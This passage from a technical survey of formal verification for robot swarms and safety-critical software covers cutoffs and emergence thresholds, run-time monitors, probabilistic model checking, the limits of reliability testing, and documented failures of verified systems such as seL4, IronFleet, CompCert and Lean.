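
for every n ≥ c, S(n) satisfies φ exactly when S(c) does.

With a cutoff, only the sizes from m to c need checking. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) gives a classic example from Emerson and Namjoshi, in which identical processes form a ring and pass a token round it. A property of each process has a cutoff of 2. A property of two neighbouring processes has a cutoff of 3, so if it holds for every pair of neighbours in a ring of three, it also holds for every pair in a ring of a thousand.

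The whole procedure for a swarm is:

1. Check the property on the abstract model. If it holds there, it holds for all larger swarms.
2. If it fails, try one size after another until a real swarm of c robots can imitate the abstract model that follows c − 1 robots exactly. Kouvaros and Lomuscio proved that c is then a cutoff.
3. Check every size from m to c.

The second step may never finish, because some swarms have no cutoff. *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems (technical report)* (2021) adds that most cutoff methods must be tuned for each class of system. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) avoids cutoffs and works directly with logical formulas that describe systems of any size.

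### A cutoff of three for the alpha algorithm

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied the procedure to the alpha algorithm on a 5 × 5 wrap-around grid, with a radio range of one square and robots that move in step. All robots start in the same square and choose their headings at random. The property failed in the abstract model, and after about nine minutes the tool found a cutoff of 3. It then checked the three remaining sizes. A single robot fails the property because it has no other robot to connect to, two robots satisfy it, and three fail it. Because 3 is the cutoff, the alpha algorithm fails the property for every swarm of more than two robots.

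The model with three robots had 177,243 states and took 15 seconds to check. Direct checks of larger swarms, run for comparison, took more than three minutes with five robots and timed out with seven.

The paper gives α as 2, but its results fit α = 1, which means that a robot needs only one neighbour. The paper counts a robot as connected if at least α + 1 robots are in range, including the robot itself. With α = 2, a swarm of two could never be connected, yet the paper reports that two robots satisfy the property. In its three-robot counterexample, a pair of robots also stays connected without the third. Dixon and colleagues used α = 1 in most of their checks. Kouvaros's doctoral thesis, *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems* (2015), repeats the value 2 and the same counterexample.

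We can confirm this failure at every size without the tool. If one robot goes west and all the others go east, after one step they are two squares apart and out of range. The single robot turns round and follows, always two squares behind. The others share a square, so they don't detect that it is missing. This works for three or more robots. A counterexample is often easy to extend to other sizes in this way. The abstract model and the cutoff are more useful when a property is true, because no single execution can prove it.

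The result also doesn't show how often robots get lost. If ten robots choose among four headings at random, the chance that nine go one way and one goes the opposite way is 40 in 4¹⁰, or about one in 26,000. A failure this rare still counts as a counterexample, though the total risk may be higher because other starts may also lead to a lost robot.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio left out collision avoidance and let any number of robots share a square, because their method requires a finite grid. If each square held only one robot, a 5 × 5 grid would have room for 25, and the number of robots could not grow without limit.

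### A positive result that may depend on the grid

In 2017 the same researchers, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, added faults in *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, letting some robots get stuck on a heading, overlook neighbours or fail to change mode. They report that in swarms of any size the healthy robots are still connected infinitely often if one robot in four is faulty, but not if one in three is.

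This differs from their earlier finding that swarms of three or more fail even without faults, but the two models have different starting conditions. In the later one, all four headings are present among the robots at the start, which rules out the case where all but one go east.

The grid may explain the rest. On a 5 × 5 grid that wraps round, with a range of one square, two robots that drive steadily at right angles to each other come within range at least once every five steps. Each robot is in or next to the other's line of travel for three steps out of every five, so these periods must overlap. On an open floor, the same two robots would eventually drive apart for good. So when the robots start with all four headings among them, a lost robot has repeated chances to come back into range that it would not have in a field or a harbour.

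Dixon and colleagues could test a single counterexample by transferring it to an unlimited floor. A proof that a property holds covers all executions on the grid at once and cannot be transferred in a similar way. The figure of one faulty robot in four therefore needs further evidence before it can be used as a safety margin for real robots.

### Properties that hold only from some size on

Some behaviours need a minimum number of robots. The e-puck swarm that travelled to a beacon, for example, needed at least five. Adding robots can also cause failures. A rule might keep ten flying robots in formation but fail when an eleventh joins. Designers may therefore want to know whether a property holds for all swarms of at least a certain size, even if smaller swarms violate it.

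Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, define an emergence threshold for a given property as a number t such that every swarm of t or more robots has the property. The emergence identification problem is to find such a number or show that none exists. A cutoff, by contrast, guarantees only that larger swarms either all have the property or all lack it.

Their procedure for this problem always finishes because a robot in this model can react to which actions its neighbours perform, but not to how many neighbours perform each one. An extra robot can therefore copy an existing one, from the same starting state, without changing what the others do, so a larger swarm can do everything a smaller one can, and possibly more. A formula of limited complexity can distinguish only finitely many kinds of behaviour, so once the swarm reaches some size, adding robots doesn't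 change whether the formula is true. The procedure calculates such a size and checks the property there. If the property holds, that size is an emergence threshold. If it fails, it also fails for every larger swarm, so no threshold exists.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio illustrated the procedure with the beta algorithm, which Nembrini designed to overcome the problem with bridges. It works much like the rule of the containment swarm, whose robots also tell each other who their neighbours are. In the simplified version that Kouvaros and Lomuscio used, a robot follows these rules:

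- If it has lost a neighbour, and fewer than β of its other neighbours are still in contact with that robot, it turns round.
- Otherwise, if it has gained neighbours, it turns left or right at random.
- Otherwise it drives on.

In the three-robot counterexample to the alpha algorithm, A and B did not react to losing contact with C because they were still in contact with each other. Under the beta algorithm with β = 1, A and B would each detect that both had lost contact with C, and both would turn back.

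They checked whether every robot knows that it will eventually become and remain connected to every other robot, either directly or through other robots. A robot "knows" a statement if the statement is true in every situation the robot cannot tell apart from its present one. For a 5 × 5 grid with a range of one square, they calculated a size of 16. The property fails for 16 robots, so it fails for every swarm of 16 or more, and they concluded that the robots never settle into a stable cluster.

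This is poor evidence against the beta algorithm. The example sets β to 0, and as the rule is worded, a robot turns back only if fewer than zero neighbours are still in contact with the lost one. That can never happen, so unless the full model treats the threshold differently, this setting switches off the rule that sets the beta algorithm apart. The property is also much stricter than the one for the alpha algorithm. A swarm that keeps breaking apart and rejoining within seconds would violate it, although Winfield and colleagues would call such a swarm coherent. The example does show how the procedure works, but the procedure had not yet been built into a tool.

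A swarm can also fall below its emergence threshold when robots break down. If a property holds for 16 or more robots, a swarm that starts with 16 loses the guarantee when the first one fails. Starting with more robots leaves a margin, but as the estimates for the e-pucks showed, a larger swarm can be less reliable.

### Agents with neural perception

In all these models, a robot's program is a short list of rules. In 2024 Kouvaros and colleagues extended the approach to agents that perceive the world through a neural network and then act by ordinary rules. As before, an abstract agent represents any number of additional agents. The properties can cover only a fixed number of steps.

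Their test case was a game about guarding a colony. Each agent has up to four health points and starts with three. Guarding costs two points, and resting restores one if another agent is on guard. If no agent guards, they all lose three. A network with two hidden layers of four units each takes an agent's health as its only input and determines whether the agent is willing to guard. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning in games with four agents.

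They first asked whether the game could unfold so that two given agents were both still alive after k steps. For k = 2, this is possible in any colony of two or more agents. For k = 3, 4 and 5, it is possible in any colony of three or more agents but not in a colony of two, so 3 is an emergence threshold. The result covers colonies of every size, although directly checking just six agents for four or five steps exceeded the one-hour time limit.

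They also asked whether the agents survive in every possible course of the game, which is closer to what a safety engineer would want to know. Survival is not guaranteed even for one step, because the network only makes an agent willing to guard, and the rules still let it rest. If all the agents rest, each loses its three points and dies. The threshold of 3 therefore shows only that survival is possible in a large enough colony.

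This is an advance in method, but the network is much smaller than any that processes camera images, and the agents don't move. Even the abstract model, which is supposed to save work, reached the one-hour limit in some of the checks that covered every possible course of the game.

### Collisions, people and open space

None of these models contains a person, a wall or a robot with a physical size. The alpha and beta models place robots on a grid, and the guarding game has no positions. A tool can use them to find out whether a robot gets lost, but "the robot never hits a person" cannot be written as a formula about their variables. Radio range on the grid is also exact, whereas a real signal becomes unreliable near its limit. Dixon and colleagues suggest adding probabilities to represent this.

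The models also leave out collisions between robots. The published NuSMV file for two robots contains a line requiring that they are never in the same square. NuSMV treats this line as an assumption, so if both robots were about to drive into the same empty square, it would discard that step instead of reporting a collision. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's model lets robots share a square without consequences. Neither model can therefore support a claim that alpha robots don't run into each other. Checking that claim requires models of continuous motion, so *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) cites tools that compute reachable sets.

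The limit to a finite grid may be easier to remove. In *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio combine their method with predicate abstraction, which replaces a variable with facts about it, such as whether a number is even. The combined method can handle any number of agents whose variables can take infinitely many values. A position on a floor without edges is such a variable, but they have not reported applying the method to the alpha algorithm.

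## Run-time checks and probabilities where no full proof exists

A proof made in advance has to cover everything a system might do. Engineers may be unable to build a model that allows such a proof for a drone in gusty wind or a robot steered by a large neural network. They can then get weaker assurance by checking the system while it runs and intervening before it does something undesirable, or by estimating how often it will fail.

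### A monitor and its fallback

A run-time monitor is a small program that checks a larger one, the main controller, as it runs. Normally it passes on the controller's commands unchanged. When it detects an approaching violation, it switches to a fallback, such as full braking. The main controller doesn't have to be verified, because the proof only has to cover the monitor, the switch and the fallback.

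The monitor must act while the fallback still works. Let F be the set of states from which the fallback, started immediately, keeps the system safe from then on. A monitor that checks at intervals should let the main controller continue only if the system is certain to stay safe until the next check and to be in F at that check. If the system starts in F, it is then in F at every check, whatever the main controller does, so membership in F at each check is another inductive invariant.

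The warehouse robot, for example, needs 1.05 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. If the monitor checks every half-second, the robot covers another 0.75 metres between checks, so the monitor has to brake for any stationary obstacle closer than 1.80 metres.

This argument assumes that the fallback is safe in every state the designers put in F. Braking is not a safe fallback for a fixed-wing aircraft, which falls if it stops, and it is a poor one for a robot that could block a fire exit. If the designers include a state in which the fallback is dangerous, the system can still cause harm even with a proof that the monitor always switches in time.

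### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* analysed monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it just before a violation. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far, so it cannot compare them with other possible executions. It therefore cannot enforce noninterference, the rule that secret commands must not affect what outsiders observe. It also cannot allow a violation that a later step might correct, because the program might stop first. If it rejects an execution, it must do so after finitely many steps. Schneider showed that only safety properties meet all these conditions. A monitor cannot enforce "a lost robot eventually rejoins", for example, because the robot has not violated it at any step.

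There are also safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is one, because time keeps passing even if the monitor halts the program. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines the theory by distinguishing between actions a monitor can prevent and actions it can only observe. A robot's monitor can only observe people's movements, so it can enforce "the robot never drives into anyone" but not "nobody ever comes within a metre of the robot".

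Some monitors can hold back a program's actions and insert their own, as well as halt it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that such monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some requirements that are not safety properties. For example, if every payment must eventually be followed by a delivery, the monitor can hold back the payment until the goods arrive and then release both. If the goods never arrive, no payment is made. This works for messages and payments because they can be delayed, but a monitor cannot hold back a movement that a robot has already made. Safety properties therefore remain the practical limit for moving machines.

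Schneider also points out that a monitor depends heavily on its description of events. A rule against a program sending messages after reading a file works only if the rule's author has identified every way of sending a message. The monitored program must also be unable to interfere with the monitor.

### One stopping rule for a nuclear inspection robot

Benjumea and colleagues tested Safe-ROS, a design whose verified part is very small, on a robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The main controller uses standard navigation software, which estimates the robot's position and plans its route by unverified probabilistic methods. The monitor's only rule is to send a stop request if an obstacle is too close. A third program, the interceptor, sits between the navigation software and the wheels. The researchers modelled it in Dafny and proved that it outputs only zero speed after a stop request and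 otherwise passes commands on unchanged.

The interceptor on the robot is written in Python, so this proof covers only a Dafny model of it, and the model seems to differ from the original. In the model, a stop lasts until a message cancels it. In the paper's description, the robot starts driving again once no new stop requests arrive. If the connection to the monitor failed while an obstacle was near, the robot would stay stopped according to the model but drive on according to the description.

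In simulation, the monitor intervened so often that the researchers changed the navigation settings to keep planned routes away from obstacles, and it still intervened several times after that. The verified rule triggers at 5 centimetres and does not take speed into account, so whether the monitor intervenes early enough needs to be tested. A robot with the warehouse robot's reaction time and brakes could stop within that distance only from speeds below about 0.19 metres per second.

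The monitor and the navigation software also share a laser scanner and a computer. If the scanner misses an obstacle, both programs miss it, and a computer crash could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues plan to use separate hardware in a final version. They also warn that stopping does not guarantee safety, since the robot may stop near a hazard. They say a fuller safety argument would have to define safe states and explain how the robot recovers.

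### Eight drones that check one another

In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Grant Phillips, Hoang-Dung Tran and Justin Bradley report flying eight quadcopters outdoors with a monitor on each. Only 8% of the 330 recent papers they surveyed on swarms and multi-robot systems included outdoor experiments, and only 1% used more than three drones.

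Every half-second, each drone does the following:

1. It computes a box that should contain every position it could reach in the next 4 seconds.
2. It broadcasts the box by radio.
3. It compares the boxes it receives with its own.
4. If two boxes overlap, it brakes and hovers until the ground station gives the all-clear.

The box overestimates the reachable set. The drone first computes a rough box using a single 4-second slice, then keeps halving the slice length and recomputing the box until about 5 milliseconds have passed. Shorter slices give a smaller box and so fewer false alarms.

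A complete check takes 500 to 520 milliseconds on average, including about 300 to 500 milliseconds for the radio. In the second round of flights, each drone's slowest transmission took between 1.9 and 2.8 seconds, about half or more of the 4-second horizon. The drones' small computers could process boxes from hundreds of other drones in the available time, but the radio network would overload with far fewer.

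To test the system, the researchers interrupted a routine flight by ordering all the drones to the same point at the same altitude. The drones detected all 140 forced conflicts, on average 3.2 seconds before the collision would have happened, and none collided.

The mathematics guarantees only that two drones cannot collide during the time both their boxes cover if the boxes do not overlap and each drone stays inside its own. But the motion model assumes that a drone keeps its present velocity, apart from an allowance for measurement error. If the allowance is 1.5 metres for position and 1.5 metres per second for speed, a hovering drone's box for the next 4 seconds extends 1.5 + 4 × 1.5 = 7.5 metres in each direction. A drone that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared travels 16 metres in that time, so it leaves the box. Computing new boxes every half-second corrects much of this error,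 because a drone's box grows as it speeds up. The warning is then shorter rather than absent, but no theorem gives the shortest possible warning or shows that the drones can brake within it.

The boxes must also arrive. On average, each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. Phillips and colleagues calculate that at least one of five consecutive messages gets through with probability

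1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%.

This treats each loss as independent of the one before. Radio losses often come in bursts. If 40% of messages are lost overall, but a lost message is followed by another loss 80% of the time, all five are lost with probability 0.4 × 0.8⁴, or about 16%. The 99% is also the chance that a warning arrives before the collision, which may be too late to brake. (The formula the researchers derive for the interval between messages adds the radio delay to the 4-second horizon when it should subtract it. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, it allows an interval of 1.1 seconds instead of 0.9. The half-second interval they used satisfies both versions.)

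The evidence that the whole system works is therefore the 140 successes. Suppose each forced conflict has the same probability p of going undetected, independently of the others. Then 140 successes in a row have probability (1 − p)¹⁴⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 2.1%. So with 95% confidence, the drones miss at most about one conflict in 47.

The conflicts were probably not independent, though. The 140 flights took place in six deployments, and in each test all the drones got the same order at the same moment, in the same wind and with the same radio traffic. If only the six deployments count as independent trials, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 39%. The evidence supports a limit somewhere between these figures. The conflicts were also all of one type. A drone with a badly wrong GPS position, for example, would broadcast a box in the wrong place, and ordering drones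 to meet at one point does not test for that.

### Exact and estimated probabilities

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely an event is in a model whose steps have known probabilities. Let P(s, s′) be the probability that the next state after s is s′, and let pₖ(s) be the probability of reaching a bad state within k steps from s. This probability is 1 if s is bad. For any other state, p₀(s) = 0 and

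pₖ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · pₖ₋₁(s′), summed over all states s′.

The tool applies this rule k times. Apart from rounding, the answer is exact for the model, but it can be no more accurate than the probabilities entered into the model. In the radio calculation, the chance of losing five messages in a row is 1% in one model and 16% in the other, and each result is exact for its model.

If a model has too many states to check exhaustively, statistical model checking runs it many times at random and counts how often an undesirable event occurs. With 4,000 runs, the estimate is within about 1.6 percentage points of the model's true probability, at 95% confidence. This precision doesn't depend on the number of states, so the method suits large swarms. It works much less well for rare events. Showing that a collision happens in fewer than one run in a million takes about three million runs without a collision.

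In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt applied both methods to a swarm of small fixed-wing aircraft that searches for a person up to about 500 metres away and sets up a radio link. Some aircraft stay in place as relays. Each relay stores a number, modelled on ants' scent trails, that influences which way later aircraft turn. The model checker PRISM could calculate exact probabilities for swarms of five, six and seven aircraft. Larger swarms had too many states for exact calculation, so the researchers sampled runs for swarms of up to 20. With five aircraft, the chance of reaching the person within 30 minutes ranged from 98% to 4%, depending on where the person was. On average, the results were close to those of an earlier, more detailed simulation.

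These figures can help someone decide how many aircraft to send, but not assess the risk of collisions, because the model assumes that flying at different altitudes always prevents them. In the earlier simulation, about 195 of 7,500 aircraft (2.6%) collided. Gainer and colleagues considered this rare enough to ignore, which may be reasonable for estimating search times, but collisions would be the first thing to include in a model for safety analysis.

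A tool can also prove a lower limit on a probability that holds for every swarm above some size. Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, studied robots that patrol a grid by always moving to the neighbouring cell with the fewest visits. They use the fact that in a large enough swarm, some robot will almost certainly carry out each action possible at a given step. Their tool calculates the exact probability only for an abstract model in which this always happens. It then finds a number of robots at or above which the lower limit holds for every swarm.

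On a 3 × 3 grid that wraps round, any swarm of 51 or more robots has at least a 99% probability of visiting every cell within seven time steps. Seven steps allow only two moves, the minimum needed to reach the farthest cells. On a 5 × 5 grid, the same probability holds for 183 or more robots within 13 steps. On a 10 × 10 grid, the tool ran out of time before it found a threshold, even for a probability of 25%. Smaller swarms may also succeed, since the method does not look for the lowest threshold.

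### Comparing a model, simulations and real robots

Any of these methods can give wrong results if the model is wrong, so some researchers apply several to the same system and compare the results. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) call this a corroborative approach in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*. In their example, five robots in a cloakroom look for three carriers (platforms that hold people's belongings) and take them to a delivery area. No robot may enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one may be in the amber zone around it.

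They ran 1,000 simulations with simplified physics, 10 with detailed physics and 5 trials with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. At every level, robots broke the fire-exit rule. The average times in the detailed simulation and in reality were quite different:

| Situation | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
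| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

The real figures are approximate, because the cameras that tracked the robots sometimes lost sight of one under a carrier, once for 22.8 seconds.

The researchers also checked formal models in PRISM, but these provide little independent evidence because they were built from averages of the simulation data, with one time step per second. In the model based on the detailed simulation, a robot is in the red zone for 46 of the 200 steps, which reproduces the simulation's 46 seconds. Model checking normally finds executions that nobody has tried, but a model built from averaged recordings cannot contain them. In the model based on the simplified simulation, the figure is 14 steps, so the red-zone problem looked smaller the less realistic the test was.

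A single real trial would have been enough to show a violation of the fire-exit rule. Agreement between methods matters more when none of them finds a violation, but the evidence here is weaker. Five real trials without a violation would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with violations in up to 45% of runs. A thousand simulations without a violation would lower that limit to 0.3%, but only for the simulator, and more than one robot was in the amber zone for four times as long in the real trials as in the better simulator. Comparing methods is still worthwhile because it reveals such gaps. The simulations alone would not have shown how far they underestimated the problem.

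### How long one must test for a rare failure

Engineers often require that a dangerous failure happen less than once in a billion hours. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, one needs a test long enough for this probability to fall to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ.

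For λ = 10⁻⁹, that is about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one machine and 342 years on a thousand machines. The test must also resemble real use, because software fails only on particular inputs, and its failure rate depends on how often those inputs occur.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined two ways around this problem. One is to record how reliability improves as programmers fix errors, then extrapolate. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last of those errors would take about 340,000 years of testing.

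Another method is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority output. If each version fails with probability p on a given input, and the failures are independent, the probability that two or more fail together is about 3p². For p = 10⁻⁶, this is 3 × 10⁻¹². But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

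A shorter test cannot confirm that the versions fail independently either. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours. Independence would put the joint failure rate at about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, but the true rate might be 10⁻⁵. A year of testing would then have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the engineers might claim a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Butler and Finelli conclude that no feasible experiment can establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical real-time software. Engineers must either accept weaker requirements or stop expecting experiments to confirm that software meets the strong ones. They add that experiments can't settle whether formal verification or redundant versions of the software work better at these failure rates, so the choice has to rest on extrapolation or other kinds of reasoning.

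### Replies to Butler and Finelli

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, says that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be scientifically justified. Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of extremely low rates of dangerous failure that nobody can demonstrate.

Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that reliability figures for software matter when someone has to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He argues that these figures can be obtained in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require them, and engineers who only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

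This is compatible with Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, which allows an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. Suppose a program receives one input a month and needs a tenth of a second to process it. If its target is one failure in a billion ten-hour periods, it can fail on at most about one input in 14 million. At ten inputs per second, it would need to run for about 48 days without a failure to give 95% confidence that it meets the target. The testers would also need a quick way to check each answer. Butler and Finelli set such systems aside because software that controls a machine continuously, such as a flight control system, handles ten or more inputs every second.

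A monitor may come closer to the exception, since it has to intervene only occasionally. Suppose the main controller causes a conflict once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one conflict in 1,000. Collisions then occur about once in a million hours. Demonstrating this directly would take 3 million hours of testing. Testing the controller and monitor separately would take 3,000 hours of operation without a conflict and 3,000 forced conflicts without a miss, to support each figure at 95% confidence. The eight drones' 140 conflicts provide initial evidence about the monitor's miss rate.

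Multiplying the figures is valid only if the forced conflicts resemble the ones the main controller causes in normal operation. In Safe-ROS, both programs use the same scanner, so a real conflict may arise because the scanner has missed an obstacle, and then the monitor will miss it too. Testers who put barrels that the scanner can detect in the robot's way would measure a miss rate that does not apply to such cases.

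## What a proof takes for granted, and how verified systems have failed

Every proof depends on a trusted base that it does not examine. This base consists of the specification, the model of the hardware and surroundings, any unverified code, the compiler, the run-time library and the program that checks the proof. An error in any of them can let a verified system fail, and researchers have documented failures in all of them.

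### What seL4's developers assume

The developers of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, publish their assumptions. Their original paper, *seL4*, took the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code to be correct. For some processors they have since removed the compiler from this list, because automatic tools now verify the finished machine code against the C code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the rest:

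| Assumption | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines for ARM processors) | Errors on entering or leaving the kernel |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code do their job | The kernel starts in a state the proof does not cover |
| The hardware works as specified | Faulty chips, tampering, cosmic rays |
| Caches and similar hardware do not affect the kernel's behaviour | The kernel reads out-of-date data |
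| The developers found every condition that keeps the kernel's own memory accesses normal | A condition they overlooked |
| Devices do not write to memory they should leave alone | A network card overwrites the kernel |
| The model includes every way information can leak (for the confidentiality proof only) | Leaks through timing |

The developers know that the last assumption is false, so their confidentiality proof covers only the channels in the model. A program might still infer another program's secret from how long an operation takes.

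Whether the assumption about devices holds depends on whoever builds the system. Many devices write to memory without going through the processor. If a driver gives a network card the wrong address, the card can overwrite the kernel even though the kernel's code has been proved correct. A reply on the seL4 mailing list explains that the kernel cannot generally prevent this, so users have to validate the assumption for their own system. They can list every device with such access, verify its driver, or use an IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory a device can reach. The talk *seL4 as a CPU Driver* (2024) argues that seL4's hardware assumptions don't match modern chips, which contain many components that run their own untrustworthy firmware.

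The seL4 developers also assume that their proof checker works. They advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the other assumptions first, because those are much more likely to cause problems. Failures elsewhere mostly support this advice, although in 2026 a proof checker failed too.

### Specifications that leave something out

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three in verification tools and 11 in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk.

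One of the specification bugs concerned repeated requests. A network may deliver a request twice, or a client may resend it after getting no answer, but the server should carry it out only once. IronFleet's server did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the duplicate check by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. If a programmer made such a change by accident, a bank using the server might make the same payment twice. As with the Wi-Fi proofs that KRACK bypassed, the specification omitted something users take for granted. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, and they added a comment to the source code.

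The seven-line change is another example of breaking a system on purpose to test a specification. Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that disables conditions and statements at random and looks for altered programs that still pass. For three of IronFleet's functions, it averaged 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that disabled the duplicate check. They also confirmed the omission by proving, from the specification alone, that a counter could reach any value after a single operation.

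### Wrong models of the machine and the network

CompCert, the verified C compiler, has a proof that if it compiles a program whose behaviour the C language defines, the resulting assembly code behaves the same way. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers. They generated random C programs with their tool Csmith, compiled each program with several compilers, and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in total.

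Two of CompCert's bugs came from its model of PowerPC processors. CompCert generated an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but the instruction holds this number in a 16-bit signed field, which allows at most 32,768. The model did not include this limit, so the proof permitted an instruction that the processor does not have. No faulty program resulted, because the assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected the instruction.

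A false assumption can also stay harmless until somebody makes an apparently correct change. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes operations that overwrote certain processor registers although CompCert's model listed them as unchanged. This apparently never produced wrong code, because the compiler kept no values there that it needed later. But if a programmer had added an optimisation that kept such values there, CompCert would have generated wrong code even though every proof succeeded.

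Chapar's algorithms assume that every message arrives exactly once, but its servers used UDP, a network protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. One lost message could permanently hide an update from a server's users, and a duplicate could restore an old value. Chapar's developers answered that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as assumed. That is true, just as the braking proof holds if the floor is dry. Fonseca and colleagues' test kit reveals such faults by dropping, duplicating and reordering messages.

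### Unverified code next to verified code

Csmith also found six bugs in CompCert's front end, which was not verified at the time. One bug made a compiled program treat −1 as larger than an expression that is always 0 or 1. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover the kind of type conversion involved.

In Verdi, the agreement protocol was verified but the code that saved data to disk was not. Each server periodically wrote a snapshot of its data, but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk. If the server crashed between these two steps, it lost the data. Fonseca and colleagues' test kit detects this bug by running the connecting layer without the verified code, using small programs that check whether the layer has the properties the verified code depends on.

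A more recent example is lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. One of its main theorems is that, for any data under one gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Kiran Gopinathan had the AI model Claude attack the library in April 2026. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up. Sixteen fuzzers then ran for about 19 hours and tried 105,823,818 inputs. They found no memory errors in the verified application code, but they found a way to crash the library's archive parser.

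The parser reads the size of the compressed data from a ZIP file's header and requests that much memory, so a 156-byte file whose header gives a size of several exabytes crashes it. The standard unzip program first checks the header's figure against the file's real size. No theorem covered the parser, which a list of the functions without theorems would have shown. The functions on such a list that read untrusted files are the ones to test first.

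### From the proof to the running program

The verified part of CompCert produces a list of instructions, and unverified code then writes them out as text. For some instructions that multiply two numbers and add a third, this code wrote the numbers in the wrong order, which could turn 2 × 3 + 4 into 3 × 4 + 2. Nobody noticed for a long time because programs rarely use these instructions. In a version of CompCert for another processor, the developers found a similar error by compiling random programs and comparing the results with those of an ordinary compiler.

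Some projects translate their code into a separate language for proofs, and this translation can also go wrong before the proof begins. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, shows that one such translation, from Rust, can omit security flaws in the original code, so that a proof succeeds for a flawed program.

Lean has a logical definition of each function, which proofs use, and a compiled version, which the computer runs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* reports a text function whose two versions gave different answers. Because Lean lets a proof use the results of compiled code, this mismatch made it possible to prove a contradiction, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The security firm used this to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers removed the mismatch within five days.

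In that case the check is simple, because Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, and the list showed that the proof relied on the compiler. But the same mismatch can affect a proof about a program written in good faith, since the theorem describes the logical version and the user runs the compiled one. Engineers can detect this by running both versions on the same inputs. They can also verify the machine code itself, as seL4's developers do.

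### The run-time library

Gopinathan's most serious finding was in Lean's run-time library, which supplies memory to Lean programs. When a program requested a block of nearly the largest possible size, the library's calculation overflowed to a small number, so it reserved a tiny block and the program could then write past the end. Every version of Lean 4 had this error at the time. Claude had built the programs with a tool that detects writes outside reserved memory, which revealed the error when it occurred.

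A library can behave unexpectedly without contradicting its documentation. When a Chapar server tried to send a message that was too large, a library kept the first part and could attach it to the next message. Other servers then received well-formed commands that no client had sent.

Verified code can also run out of resources. One function in Verdi, generated from verified code, calls itself once for every entry in a list, and each unfinished call takes up memory. When another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function used up the available memory and crashed. It would have computed the right list with enough memory, but the theorem did not cover memory use. Fonseca and colleagues, whose test kit does not detect this bug, suggest running such code on demanding inputs and monitoring its memory use.

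### Proof checkers and the tools around them

A correct checker is no help if the surrounding tools misread its output. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading at a line reporting that verification had finished without errors, so it missed a second line reporting that the prover had crashed. When the prover crashed, the build tool would accept any program, even one asserting that false is true. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because the package combined it with incompatible files. Fonseca and colleagues recommend occasionally giving the tools a false statement to see whether they reject it.

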